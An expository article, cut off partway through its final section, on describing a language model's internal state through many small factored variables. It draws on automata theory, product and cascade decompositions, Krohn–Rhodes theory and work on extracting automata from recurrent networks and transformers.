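# Describing a language model's state as many small variables instead of one automaton

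## Background: automata, language model state and the problem of size

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and after each token it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Its state is the information it keeps from the text so far that affects how it processes the rest. An automaton, the classical description of a machine with states, lists every state and gives a rule for moving between them. For a large language model, that list would be too long to write down. A factored description instead treats the state as a combination of many small variables, each with a few possible values, just as a calendar identifies 366 dates by combining twelve months with thirty-one day numbers. The main candidates for these variables are features, which are properties of the input that a network represents in its internal activity.

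### Automata and their states

An automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input symbol. In a Moore machine, each state also has an output. *Learning Product Automata* (2017) defines a Moore machine by six items: a set Q of states, a set I of inputs, a set O of outputs, a transition function from Q × I to Q, an output function from Q to O, and an initial state. The size of the machine is the number of states in Q.

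A machine that reads a's and b's and outputs whether the number of a's so far is even needs two states, "even" and "odd". An a switches the state and a b leaves it unchanged. The strings abba and bbb both leave the machine in "even", so if the same input follows each of them, the machine's outputs from then on will be the same.

State can be defined without reference to how the machine was built. Two histories belong to the same state if every possible continuation leads to the same outputs after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Park and Choi (2026) recall in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, these classes of histories are the states of the smallest automaton for any language that a finite automaton can recognize. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, use the example of repeated ab (the empty string, ab, abab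 and so on). One class holds the complete strings, another holds those that still need a b, and an error class holds strings such as abb that no continuation can complete.

Language models output probabilities, so the definition needs a probabilistic form. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, provides one. *Computational Mechanics* defines a "causal state" as the set of all histories with the same conditional distribution over futures.

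### Reading an automaton off a network

A recurrent neural network also reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers after each one. To extract an automaton from it, researchers divide the space of possible vectors into regions, treat each region as a state, run the network on many strings and record which region each symbol leads to. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces the method to work by Giles and colleagues in the early 1990s, who formed the regions by clustering and recovered automata from networks trained on small artificial languages. Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network which robustly models one of these languages must organize its state space to match the automaton, which gives a theoretical reason to expect extraction to succeed in such cases. In practice, two vectors in the same region may lead to different regions on the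 same symbol, and the extractor then has to split the region or use the most common transition.

The simplest way to draw the regions is with a grid. In 1996, Omlin and Giles cut each dimension of the vector into q equal intervals, which gives q^d regions for a vector with d dimensions. They demonstrated this on networks with 8 units. With q = 2, such a network has 2^8 = 256 regions, which a computer can easily search. A network with 1,000 units would have 2^1000 regions at the same q, or about 10^301.

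In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) tried the grid method on more modern recurrent networks. Even for their smallest networks, q = 2 meant 2^50 regions. After 1,000 seconds the method had not produced a complete automaton for these networks, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. These were usually over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but they covered almost no strings of length 1,000. Weiss and colleagues' method starts with a single region and splits it only when a string shows that the region contains histories the network treats differently. On networks trained on random ten-state languages, it mostly returned automata of ten or eleven states within 30 seconds, including for networks with 500 units per layer.

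So the explosion in that experiment came from the grid. The number q^d counts regions, but a wide network may visit few of them, or may behave the same way in many of them. Whether a small automaton exists depends on how many classes of histories the network's behavior distinguishes, and there were only ten in this case because the training language was simple. Weiss and colleagues also noted that extraction techniques of the time treated all the dimensions of a network as a single state, and they suggested separating internal states that change fast from those that change slowly, which is a modest version of the factored idea.

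### What counts as state in a transformer

A recurrent network's state is easy to identify because it is the vector the network passes from each step to the next. The network computes each new vector from the previous one and the new input.

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have no single vector of this kind. At each token position, a transformer builds up a vector, the residual stream, which its layers read from and add to. Information moves between positions through attention. Each layer computes a key and a value from the vector at every position. It also computes a query at each position, compares it with the keys from earlier positions, and mixes in their values, weighted by how well the keys match. In practice, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers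 are Multi-State RNNs*, therefore describe a transformer as a recurrent network whose state is a table that gains a row with every token.

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that the stored keys and values are a state in the full sense, because together with the next token they determine both the output probabilities and the next stored keys and values. The proof relies on the fact that a new token never changes the vectors at earlier positions. By contrast, the model computes the residual stream at the newest position afresh at each step, from the new token and the stored keys and values.

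Treating the keys and values as the state is partly a matter of convenience. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual vectors at earlier positions, so they can be discarded and recomputed. In six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generation gave identical tokens with and without stored keys and values. The residual vectors of all earlier positions, across the layers, can therefore serve as the state just as well. This matters because interpretability researchers mostly look for features in the residual stream. A feature in the newest vector belongs to the current step, and it affects later steps only insofar as it reaches later positions through keys and values, or through the token the model emits.

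Extraction methods made for recurrent networks have to work around this difference when applied to transformers. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, studied transformers that classify whole strings, and used one final-layer vector per string as the state. They acknowledge that there is no real transition from one such vector to the next, since the network processes all the tokens of a string at once. Their automata describe how this vector changes as the string gets longer, not a step that the network performs.

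### How many states a language model has

By the strict definition, a language model has one state for every text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give different final-layer vectors at the last token. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights (very smooth, with a convergent power series around each point). Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initialization therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move the weights into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.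 *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument from internal vectors to output distributions, so the prompts also differ in what the model predicts.

So no two histories merge, and the exact automaton has one state for each text that fits in the model's context window. Pakniyat describes this automaton as a Markov chain over token strings. For GPT-2, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, it has about 10^4814 states. Even if someone could print it, nobody would learn anything from it, because each state is just the text itself.

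The theorem assumes exact real numbers, though, and counts any difference, however tiny. A useful automaton would merge histories that the model treats nearly alike. Methods for extracting automata from recurrent networks already do this. Merrill and Tsilivis merge two states when both accept or both reject and their vectors point in almost the same direction. There is also some evidence that language models store more than they use. When Oren and colleagues dropped the stored rows that received the least attention, models of about 7 billion parameters from three families predicted the text of books almost as well with an eighth of a 4,096-token table. Answering questions about long documents required about half the table. But an eighth of the table is still 512 rows of keys and values, which leaves too many possible states to list.

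Attempts to build the list for large models have all started by discarding most of the state. *LUNA* (2023) notes that the hidden state for a single token in Llama-7b, counted over all layers, has 131,072 numbers. The number of regions in a grid with q = 2 would be 39,457 digits long. *LUNA* projects the vectors onto a few directions of greatest variation before dividing the space. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) do the same in *PoLLMgraph* to detect false statements in a model's output. Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) report in *ReGA* that *LUNA* needed from hundreds to millions of states, and argue that the space is too large for one abstract model to serve every purpose. They ask only whether a text is harmful, and keep only 8 to 64 directions relevant to that question. Their detector scores 0.975 on prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

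Park and Choi give a definition that fits this practice. They choose a computation, a way of observing its result, and a range of contexts, then count two inputs as the same type when the observations agree across those contexts. The number of states then depends on the question and can be small when the question is narrow.

### Features and the argument for factoring

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction or a small subspace in its activation space. If a model has a feature for French text, its activation vectors have a larger component along a certain direction when the text is French. The direction does not have to correspond to any single unit of the network.

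Researchers can use dictionary learning to look for such directions without deciding beforehand what they stand for. It finds a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation vector is close to a sum of a few of them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite vectors in this form. Researchers then read the texts on which a direction is active and try to say what it stands for.

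The argument for describing a language model's state through variables of this kind has five premises.

1. The model keeps more distinctions than anyone can list. The injectivity theorem establishes this only for exact distinctions. The premise has to hold for differences large enough to matter.

2. These distinctions vary along separate variables. Ten variables with three values each have 3^10 = 59,049 joint states but only 30 values to describe, and this growth of the joint count as a product is what computer scientists call state explosion. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, draw the corresponding contrast for the geometry of activations: the dimensions of a joint representation multiply with each added part, while those of a factored one add up.

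3. Each variable gets its next value from the input and a few other variables. If a three-valued variable depends on two others like it, then for each input symbol its rule is a table over three variables, with 27 rows. If it depends on all nine others, the table has 59,049 rows and the explosion is back.

4. Researchers can find the variables in the model's activations, and features from dictionary learning are the leading candidates.

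5. People can answer the questions they care about by looking at a few variables at a time. The harmfulness detector of Wei and colleagues is an encouraging case, but only for recognizing a property. Its transition model leaves out the tokens, because the vocabulary is too large, and so it does not describe how the input changes the state.

The conclusion is that the factored description is better because it is shorter than the automaton and still accurate enough to use. The premises can fail separately. If the third fails, researchers could read the state at any moment but would have no readable account of how it changes. If the fourth fails, the variables may exist, but dictionary learning returns something else, such as fragments or mixtures of them. A model could satisfy the first four premises and still be hard to check if the behavior that matters most depends on hundreds of variables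 at once.

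## Product automata and factored transition systems

The simplest machine whose state splits into parts is a product automaton, which consists of several automata that read the same input in parallel, each updating its state independently of the others' states. For example, we can combine the earlier two-state machine for even and odd numbers of a's with a three-state machine that counts b's and returns to 0 after every third one. The combined machine outputs both results and has 2 × 3 = 6 joint states, but we can describe it using only the 2 + 3 = 5 states of its components.

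### The formal product

*Learning Product Automata* gives the definition for Moore machines. Let M1 and M2 be two machines with the same input set I. M1 has states Q1, outputs O1, transition function δ1, output function o1 and initial state s1, and M2 has the corresponding items with the number 2. The product M1 × M2 is the Moore machine with these items:

- its states are the pairs (q1, q2), with q1 from Q1 and q2 from Q2
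- its inputs are those in I, and its outputs are pairs from O1 × O2
- its transition function is δ((q1, q2), a) = (δ1(q1, a), δ2(q2, a))
- its output function is o((q1, q2)) = (o1(q1), o2(q2))
- its initial state is (s1, s2)

Under the transition function, each component of the next state depends only on the input symbol and the same component of the current state. Repeating the construction gives products of three or more machines.

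The construction also works in reverse. Suppose each output of a machine M is a pair. Ignoring the second half of every output gives one component, and ignoring the first half gives another. Within each component, states that no longer differ in behavior can be merged. The product of the two components always behaves like M. In the best case, each component has √|M| states, where |M| is the number of states of M, so a machine with 100 states becomes two with 10 each. In the worst case, no states can be merged, and the components are two full copies of M with different outputs.

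### Variables, rules and shared labels

Planning (the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal) and model checking (the automatic verification of finite-state systems) both deal with systems that have too many states to list. Both fields therefore describe a system using variables, and each state assigns one value to every variable.

In model checking, each variable has a rule for its next value. Berezin, Campos and Clarke (1998), in *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking*, use a circuit that counts from 0 to 7 and starts again. Its state is three bits, v0, v1 and v2, with v0 the lowest, and a prime marks the next value:

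- v0′ = not v0
- v1′ = v0 xor v1
- v2′ = (v0 and v1) xor v2

In a three-bit counter, the lowest bit flips at every step, the middle bit flips when the lowest is 1, and the top bit flips when both of the others are 1. Each rule constrains the next value of one bit, and a step of the circuit is any change that satisfies all three rules. Berezin and colleagues call this composition synchronous because all the parts change at once. In an asynchronous system, only one part changes at a time. A language model is closer to the synchronous case, since a single token can change many parts of its state.

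Merging all the equations into one relation can produce a result exponentially large in the number of equations. Berezin and colleagues call this the main bottleneck in verification. They keep the equations separate and combine them only as needed, which works well because most equations in real systems involve few variables.

Planning researchers use a slightly different form. Sievers and Helmert (2021), in *Merge-and-Shrink*, define a factored transition system as a list of small transition systems, called factors, that all use the same set of labels, which name actions or events. The joint system can go from (s1, ..., sn) to (t1, ..., tn) under a label exactly when every factor i has a transition from si to ti under that label. Unlike a Moore machine, a factor may have no transition for some label in some state, and the joint system then has no transition under that label either.

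Their example has one truck, one package and three locations, A, B and C. The truck factor has three states. The package factor has four, because the package can also be in the truck, so the joint system has 12. The label for loading at A has one transition in each factor. In the truck factor, it is a loop at A, and in the package factor, it goes from A to "in the truck". Loading at A is therefore possible only when the truck and package are both there, even though neither factor tracks the other's location. The label for driving from A to B moves the truck and has a loop at every state of the package factor, because driving doesn't change the package's state. The verification model in *Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) achieves the same effect without such loops. Its components move together on the events they share, and a component stays in its current state on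 any event it does not have.

This translation loses nothing, because the product of the single-variable factors is the full system again. *Planning and Optimization* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) states this as a general theorem, which depends on planners writing actions with separate conditions and effects for each variable. In its example of a package, two trucks and two locations, 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 local values describe 16 joint states.

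The labels do a lot of the work here. If a single command "load" replaced the three loading labels, its effect on the package would depend on where the truck is, and the package's rule would have to read the truck's variable. A planner can invent as many labels as the problem requires. A language model accepts any token in any state, so its state variables cannot coordinate by blocking one. They have to read each other. For this purpose the rule form is the more useful one:

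x_i′ = f_i(a, the variables in P(i))

Here a is the input symbol, and P(i) is the set of variables that the local update rule f_i reads.

### Three degrees of coupling

If every P(i) contains only variable i itself, the variables run side by side and the system is a product automaton.

In a cascade, the variables have a fixed order, and each can read its own value and the values of those before it. The three-bit counter is a cascade with the lowest bit first. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) give an example that combines a cascade with machines running side by side. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. One machine tracks its horizontal position, another tracks its vertical position, and a third reads both positions and emits a reward. On a grid of width W and height H, the two position machines have W + H states between them and W × H joint states.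 Boyd and colleagues allow any network without loops and leave feedback for future work. They also note that cascades are the usual tool for breaking up finite automata, in the tradition of Krohn and Rhodes.

Some systems have no such order. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) describes computers connected in a ring, each either working or down. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a system with random transitions that an agent influences through its actions.) Whether a computer works at the next step depends on its own condition and that of the previous computer in the ring, so no computer comes first. A working computer keeps working with probability 0.95 if the previous one is also working, and 0.475 if the previous one is down. The probability of a joint next state is the product of these local probabilities.

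A cycle does not lengthen the rules. For a given action of the system administrator, each computer's table has four rows, so a ring of 32 computers needs 128 rows. But the cycle prevents an analyst from studying the variables in order. In a cascade, the analyst can work out how the first variable behaves on its own, then the second given the first, and so on. The ring becomes a cascade only if the analyst merges all 32 computers into one variable, which has 2^32 values, more than four billion.

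### The register machine

The running example in *Learning Product Automata* shows both what a product saves and what it wastes. The machine has a register of n bits and a head positioned at one of them. The commands L and R move the head one place left or right, wrapping around at the ends, and F flips the bit under the head. The output is the list of bits, without the head's position. If there are three bits, all initially 0, and the head starts at the first, the commands F, R, F produce the outputs 100, 100 and 110.

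Two states with the same bits and different head positions have the same output now, but an F would change different bits, so they cannot be merged. With n head positions and 2^n settings of the bits, the machine therefore has n·2^n states.

The output consists of n separate bits, so the machine splits into n components. Component l stores bit l and its own copy of the head's position. L and R move the copy, and F flips the bit only if the copy is at l. Each component has 2n states, so the n components have 2n² in total. For n = 8, that is 128 states instead of the single automaton's 2,048, and for n = 32, 2,048 instead of about 137 billion.

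However, each component has its own copy of the head. Eight components with 16 states each have 16^8 joint states, again more than four billion, but the machine can reach only 2,048 of them. All eight copies of the head start in the same place and follow the same commands, so they always agree, and the state of one component determines the head position in the other seven. The components' values are therefore far from independent, even though the components never read each other.

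Storing the head once removes this redundancy. One head with 8 values and eight bits with 2 values each have 8 + 16 = 24 local values in total. They have 8 × 2^8 = 2,048 joint assignments, which are exactly the reachable states. But the commands alone no longer determine how a bit changes, because whether F applies to it depends on the head. The system is now a cascade, with the head first.

### From 10^19 states to 54

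The register machine goes back to Rivest and Schapire's *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), which gives a general way of choosing the variables. In their setting, a robot acts on an unknown environment and observes the results. A test is a sequence of actions followed by one observation, such as "rotate left, then look". Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result from every state. Rivest and Schapire call the number of classes of equivalent tests the diversity of the environment.

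Each class then serves as a state variable whose value is the result the test would give now. After an action b, the test t gives whatever "b, then t" would have given before b. So for each action, every variable copies the old value of one variable, which may be itself.

In their version of the register, the robot sees only the leftmost bit, and L and R rotate the whole register. The variables record each bit's position relative to the robot, so there is no head to track. When the register rotates, each bit takes its neighbor's value. The dependencies between variables form a cycle, but each variable's new value depends on only one variable. The register has 2^n states and a diversity of 2n, with one variable for each bit and one for its opposite. For 32 bits, that means 64 variables instead of over four billion states. The opposites are needed because copying is the only operation allowed,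 so flipping the leftmost bit means swapping its value with its opposite's.

Their most striking example is Rubik's Cube, which has about 10^19 states and a diversity of 54. The robot sees one corner tile, one edge tile and the center tile of the front face. It can rotate the front face and turn the whole cube. Their program worked out the structure in about two minutes on a 1980s computer, after visiting roughly one state in 10^14.

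According to *Learning Product Automata*, this reduction came from using a separate automaton for each observation, here each visible tile, and reversing each automaton so that it reads the actions from last to first. To predict the color at the cube's visible corner after a series of moves, the reversed automaton only has to trace one tile back from the last move to where it started. A corner tile can only have come from one of 24 places, so this automaton has 24 states. The edge tile also has 24 possible places and the center tile has 6, which makes 54 states in total.

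When the cube runs forward, these 54 states are variables, one for each place on its surface, so they are not states in the same sense as the 10^19. Each variable has six possible colors, which makes 324 local values and about 10^42 joint assignments, of which the cube can reach only a tiny fraction. The achievement is describing the cube with 54 variables and a trivial rule for each. Reversal does not always help. *Learning Product Automata* also tried it on a set of benchmark circuits, and all but one of the reversed machines were much larger than the originals.

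### Measuring a factoring

Any automaton can be turned into a few small variables by numbering its N states in binary. Then log2 N bits, rounded up, identify the state, so a million states need twenty bits. Because this works even for an automaton with no structure, having few variables does not by itself make a description good.

If the states are numbered arbitrarily, the next value of each bit may depend on all the other bits, and its table then needs a row for every state. The twenty bits then need twenty tables of a million rows each, which together contain the same information as the original transition table.

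The 8-bit register machine has 2^11 = 2,048 states, so eleven bits are enough to number them. With an arbitrary numbering, the eleven tables can have up to 11 × 2,048 = 22,528 rows for each command. A sensible numbering uses three bits for the head and eight for the register. Moving the head right then works like the counter of Berezin and colleagues, with tables of 2, 4 and 8 rows, and moving it left takes tables of the same size. Each register bit's next value depends on its current value and the three head bits, so its table has 16 rows. The total is 14 + 8 × 16 = 142 rows, so the arbitrary numbering can need up to about 160 times as many.

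A description with small rules can still need a huge number of variables. Rivest and Schapire prove that every finite automaton has an equivalent form in which each variable only copies another. For an automaton with N states, this form has between log2 N and 2^N variables, and both extremes occur. Their example of the upper extreme has a single sensor, which detects only state 0. For every set of states, the machine has an action that leads to state 0 from inside the set and to state 1 from outside it. Each action followed by a sensor reading is a different test that needs its own variable, so a machine with 20 states needs over a million variables. Another of their machines needs at least half the maximum number of variables, with far fewer actions.

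The gain from factoring therefore lies in having small local rules without having too many of them. A simple measure adds up the sizes of the rule tables. With one row for every combination of the values that a rule reads, the total for one input symbol is

rows = sum over i of (product of the numbers of values of the variables in P(i))

For the 8-bit register machine, the measure gives:

| Description | Variables | Local values | Table rows per command |
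|---|---|---|---|
| One automaton | 1 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Eight components, each with its own head | 8 | 128 | 128 |
| One shared head and eight bits | 9 | 24 | 136 |
| Eleven bits, three of them for the head | 11 | 22 | 142 |
| Eleven bits, arbitrary numbering | 11 | 22 | up to 22,528 |

Sharing the head greatly reduces the number of values but not the number of rows, because each bit still needs a 16-row table that covers all the head positions. The comparison slightly favors the eight components, because each of their rows gives both a new head position and a new bit. If each component's bit and head count as separate variables, the components need 8 × (8 + 16) = 192 rows, which is more than the version with the shared head needs.

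The number of rows in a table can also exaggerate the length of a rule. A rule written as cases can be much shorter when many variables could matter but only a few do at any one time. For example, the whole rule for bit 5 is that it flips if the command is F and the head is at 5, and otherwise stays the same. Guestrin and colleagues call this context-specific structure. In their example, one cell of a factory may receive parts from any other cell, but while it is working on an order for cylindrical parts, only the cells with a lathe matter.

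The full description also needs these rows for every input symbol, and a language model's vocabulary is far larger than the register machine's three commands. A readable local rule for a language model would have to group tokens that have the same effect, as the rule for bit 5 groups L and R.

Guestrin and colleagues note that even when a system's rules fit on a page, finding the best actions exactly may require a separate number for every joint state. They instead used approximations built from functions of a few variables each, which let them handle problems with more than 10^40 states.

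## Which automata break into smaller ones

Only some automata split into small machines that run side by side. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns worked out the exact condition in the 1960s. It depends on how the states can be grouped into blocks, such as the even and odd numbers of a counter.

### The condition for a side-by-side split

An automaton's transitions respect a grouping of its states into blocks if, for every input symbol, any two states in the same block move to states that share a block. The current block and the input then determine the next block, so the blocks are the states of a smaller machine. Every automaton has two trivial groupings of this kind, one with all the states in a single block and one with each state in its own block. Gaži and Rovan (2007), in *Assisted Problem Solving and Decompositions of Finite Automata*, state that an automaton splits into two smaller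 machines running side by side exactly when it has two non-trivial respected groupings that together identify the state. This means that a block of one grouping and a block of the other never have more than one state in common.

A counter modulo 6 has the states 0 to 5, and each tick adds 1, with 5 going back to 0. Grouping the states by remainder when divided by 2 gives {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}, and a tick swaps the two blocks. Grouping them by remainder when divided by 3 gives {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and a tick moves each block to the next. Together, the two remainders identify the state. For example, the only even state with remainder 1 when divided by 3 is 4. The counter is therefore a two-state machine and a three-state machine running side by side.

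A counter modulo 4, by contrast, does not split side by side. We can find its respected groupings by putting two states in one block and checking which others must join them. If 0 and 1 share a block, then after a tick 1 and 2 must share one, and after another tick 2 and 3 must, so all four states end up together. The same happens with 0 and 3. Putting 0 and 2 together gives the blocks {0, 2} and {1, 3}. This is the only non-trivial respected grouping, and it does not identify the state on its own. In general, a counter modulo n splits exactly when n has at least two different prime factors. For example, a counter modulo 12 splits into counters modulo 3 and 4, but counters modulo 8 or 9 do not split.

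The condition covers exact splits, in which each state of the automaton corresponds to one joint state of the parts. When no exact split exists, smaller parts can sometimes still replace the automaton if they carry extra information. Gaži and Rovan give the example of strings in which a multiple of four a's, possibly none, comes before a positive multiple of four b's. The smallest automaton for these strings has nine states and no exact split, but two smaller machines can together recognize the same strings. One has six states and checks the a's and the order of the letters, and the other has four states and counts the b's modulo 4. After a mistake in the string, the nine-state automaton stays in a single error state, while the four-state machine keeps counting b's. That count is extra information, since it no longer affects whether the string is accepted.

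The counter modulo 4 cannot be split into smaller machines running side by side, even with extra information. If a machine with at most three states receives one tick after another, it eventually repeats every 1, 2 or 3 steps. Any number of such machines side by side therefore repeat every 1, 2, 3 or 6 steps, but the counter needs a period divisible by 4.

### Cascades and the Krohn–Rhodes theorem

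The counter modulo 4 can be split into two bits if one bit may read the other, as in the three-bit counter of Berezin and colleagues. The low bit records whether the number is even or odd, and the high bit records which of the two even or two odd numbers it is. The high bit has to read the low bit because it flips only when there is a carry, as in ordinary addition.

*On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata* (Zimmermann, 2020) proves that an automaton can always be split into a cascade of two machines if its states have one non-trivial respected grouping. The first machine tracks which block the current state is in. The second tracks which state it is within that block, so it needs only as many states as the largest block, but its moves usually depend on the first machine's state.

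Many automata have no such grouping. *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) gives efficient algorithms for finding all of a machine's respected groupings. But according to the lecture notes *Methods based on decomposition and partitioning of FSMs* (finite-state machines), useful ones are rare in industrial designs.

Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes got around this in the 1960s by allowing the cascade to have more joint states than the original automaton. They proved that a cascade built from two kinds of parts can simulate any automaton. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2023) defines the simpler kind, the flip-flop, as a machine that stores one bit and has three operations: "set" makes the bit 1, "reset" makes it 0, and "read" leaves it unchanged.

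The other parts come from groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations that contains the combination of any two of them and the reverse of each. The machine for a group has one state per operation, and each input symbol combines the current operation with another. A group is simple if the only ways to divide its operations into blocks, so that the blocks of two operations always determine the block of their combination, are to use a single block or to give each operation its own. Counters modulo a prime number come from simple groups, but some larger simple groups are not counters.

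The proof Zimmermann presents starts by excluding states one at a time. For an automaton with n states, the first machine in the cascade records one state that the automaton is not in. If an input symbol permutes the states, the excluded state moves with the others. Any other symbol sends at least two states to the same state, so it never leads to some other state, and the first machine can switch to excluding that one. The next machine excludes one of the remaining n − 1 states in the same way, and so on, so the cascade needs at most n − 1 machines. In each machine, every symbol either permutes that machine's states or sends them all to a single state.

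Zimmermann then separates each of these machines into a permutation part, which is a group, and a reset part, which needs only flip-flops. Groups that are not simple split further into cascades of simple groups.

This construction can produce a cascade much larger than the original automaton. The permutations of n states can form a group with n! members, so a ten-state automaton may lead to a component with 3,628,800 states before any further splitting. The theorem guarantees that a cascade exists, but the cascade may be large and hard to read.

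Some automata need no groups. Knorozova and Ronca describe them as the machines without periodic behavior, and a cascade of flip-flops can simulate each of them. Flip-flops in a cascade cannot count. If the same symbol keeps arriving, the first flip-flop receives the same operation every time, so its bit stops changing after one step. The second flip-flop then also receives the same operation every time, so its bit stops changing one step later. After d steps, all the bits in a cascade of d flip-flops have stopped changing, but even a counter modulo 2 has to keep alternating.

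### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects stand in a row and each input symbol rearranges them, for example by swapping the objects in the first two places. The state is the current order, so there are 5! = 120 states. Any rearrangement can be made by a series of swaps. The number of swaps can vary, but for a given rearrangement it is either always even or always odd, and this is called the rearrangement's parity.

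Parity gives a respected grouping with two blocks of 60 orders each, so the machine is a cascade of one bit for the parity and a 60-state machine for the rest. The group of the 60-state machine is A5, the group of even rearrangements of five objects. It is the smallest simple group that is not a counter, so the Krohn–Rhodes method cannot break it down further. The theorem also implies that every cascade that simulates the five-object machine has a component that contains A5, so a cascade of only flip-flops and prime counters cannot simulate that machine.

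But the state still has a good factored description. An object's next place depends only on its current place and the input symbol, so a five-state machine can track each object. Four of these machines determine the whole order, since the fifth object must be in the remaining place. Together they have 20 local values and need 20 table rows for each input symbol. By contrast, the parity bit needs 2 rows and the 60-state machine, which has to read the parity, needs 120, for a total of 122 rows, two more than the original automaton.

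Each of the four small machines still contains A5, because the even rearrangements act on its five places too. None of the machines can have fewer than five states, since four states have only 24 permutations and A5 has 60 members. So the Krohn–Rhodes theorem is a poor guide to how many state variables a system needs. It classifies the operations the parts must be able to perform, and a part with a complicated group can have very few states.

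### Factorings that explain nothing

Knorozova and Ronca recall a theorem of Letichevsky that networks of flip-flops can simulate every automaton if the flip-flops can read each other in a cycle. For example, two flip-flops x and y can count modulo 4. At each tick, x takes the opposite of y's old value and y takes x's old value. Starting from 00, the pair goes through 10, 11 and 01 and then returns to 00.

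The state of every finite machine can therefore be described as bits that influence one another. Describing a network this way is informative only if the description also limits which bits, or how many, the rule for updating each bit may read.

Limiting the update rules is not enough either, because a useful factoring must also keep the output rule simple. For example, the exact automaton of GPT-2 has one state for every text that fits in the context window. If the window slides forward one token at a time, this automaton is a cascade of 1,024 variables, one for each place in the window. The newest place takes the incoming token, and every other place copies the old value of its newer neighbor. These rules are very simple and create no cycles, but the variables only repeat the text, and the model's output can depend on all 1,024 of them at once.

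### Learning a cascade from data

Cascades can need far less training data than unrestricted automata. *Automata Cascades* (Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo, 2022) illustrates this with a game in which an agent builds a bridge. The agent first gets either steel or all three of wood, iron and fire, in any order, and then uses a factory. An automaton that checks whether the bridge is finished must remember which materials the agent has collected.

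A cascade for this takes five flip-flops. Four record whether the agent has wood, iron, fire and steel. The fifth reads the other four and switches on when the agent uses the factory and has either steel or all of wood, iron and fire. If the recipe requires amounts, such as 13 pieces of wood and 5 of iron, counters replace some of the flip-flops and the rest of the design stays the same.

The five-flip-flop version is too small to save much, since the smallest single automaton for it has only nine states. If there are twenty materials and all are necessary, the single automaton needs more than a million states, while the cascade needs 21 flip-flops.

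The data needed to choose the best of a finite set of candidate machines grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. An automaton with k input symbols and n states has n^(kn) possible transition tables, so the logarithm is k·n·log n. Ronca and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by Ishigami and Tani that the data needed for n-state automata does grow at this rate. A cascade of d components, with C candidates for each, has C^d possible forms, so the logarithm is d·log C. Ronca and colleagues show that, apart from logarithmic factors, the data needed for a cascade grows at most in proportion to the number of components times the complexity of the most complex one.

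The reduction in data depends on keeping the components simple. If the factory's rule could be any function of twenty bits, there would be 2^(2^20) candidates for that rule alone. Its logarithm is again about a million, so the reduction would disappear. The result also covers only the amount of data needed, and doesn't give a fast way to find the right cascade.

### Shallow transformers and long computations

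An automaton processes T symbols in T steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of tokens in its input, so it seems to have too few layers to follow an automaton step by step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows how it can get the same answers with fewer than T layers.

A network can simulate any automaton by combining the effects of its input symbols. Each symbol defines a function from the current state to the next state. The network can combine the functions of neighboring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 symbols. In general, the number of layers grows with log T, where T is the number of symbols, and the network's width grows with the number of states. For a product automaton, the network could run this procedure separately for each component,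 and the total width would be the sum of the components' widths instead of their product.

This matters when looking for state variables inside a transformer. Until the last round, the vector at a position describes how a stretch of text would change any starting state. It represents the current state only when that stretch reaches back to the beginning of the text.

A second method uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, and the number of layers it needs does not depend on T. For a counter, an attention layer can average over all earlier positions to obtain the total count, and the feedforward layer after it takes the remainder. For a flip-flop, attention finds the most recent set or reset. Later layers read these results from the residual stream, which connects the parts of the cascade. The method works for all solvable automata, which are those whose groups break down into prime counters. Because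 the theorem's decomposition is wasteful, the bound on the width of the residual stream grows exponentially with the number of states.

Automata that contain A5 are not solvable. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width cannot simulate such automata on inputs of every length, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Most complexity theorists expect them to be different.

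Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on a wide range of automata and found that the networks learned shortcuts through ordinary training. But the shortcuts were brittle, and the networks did poorly on sequence lengths they had not seen in training. They also did worse than recurrent networks when the training signal was limited.

### What trained networks do with permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models on rearrangements of a few objects to find out which method a trained transformer uses. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, and patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

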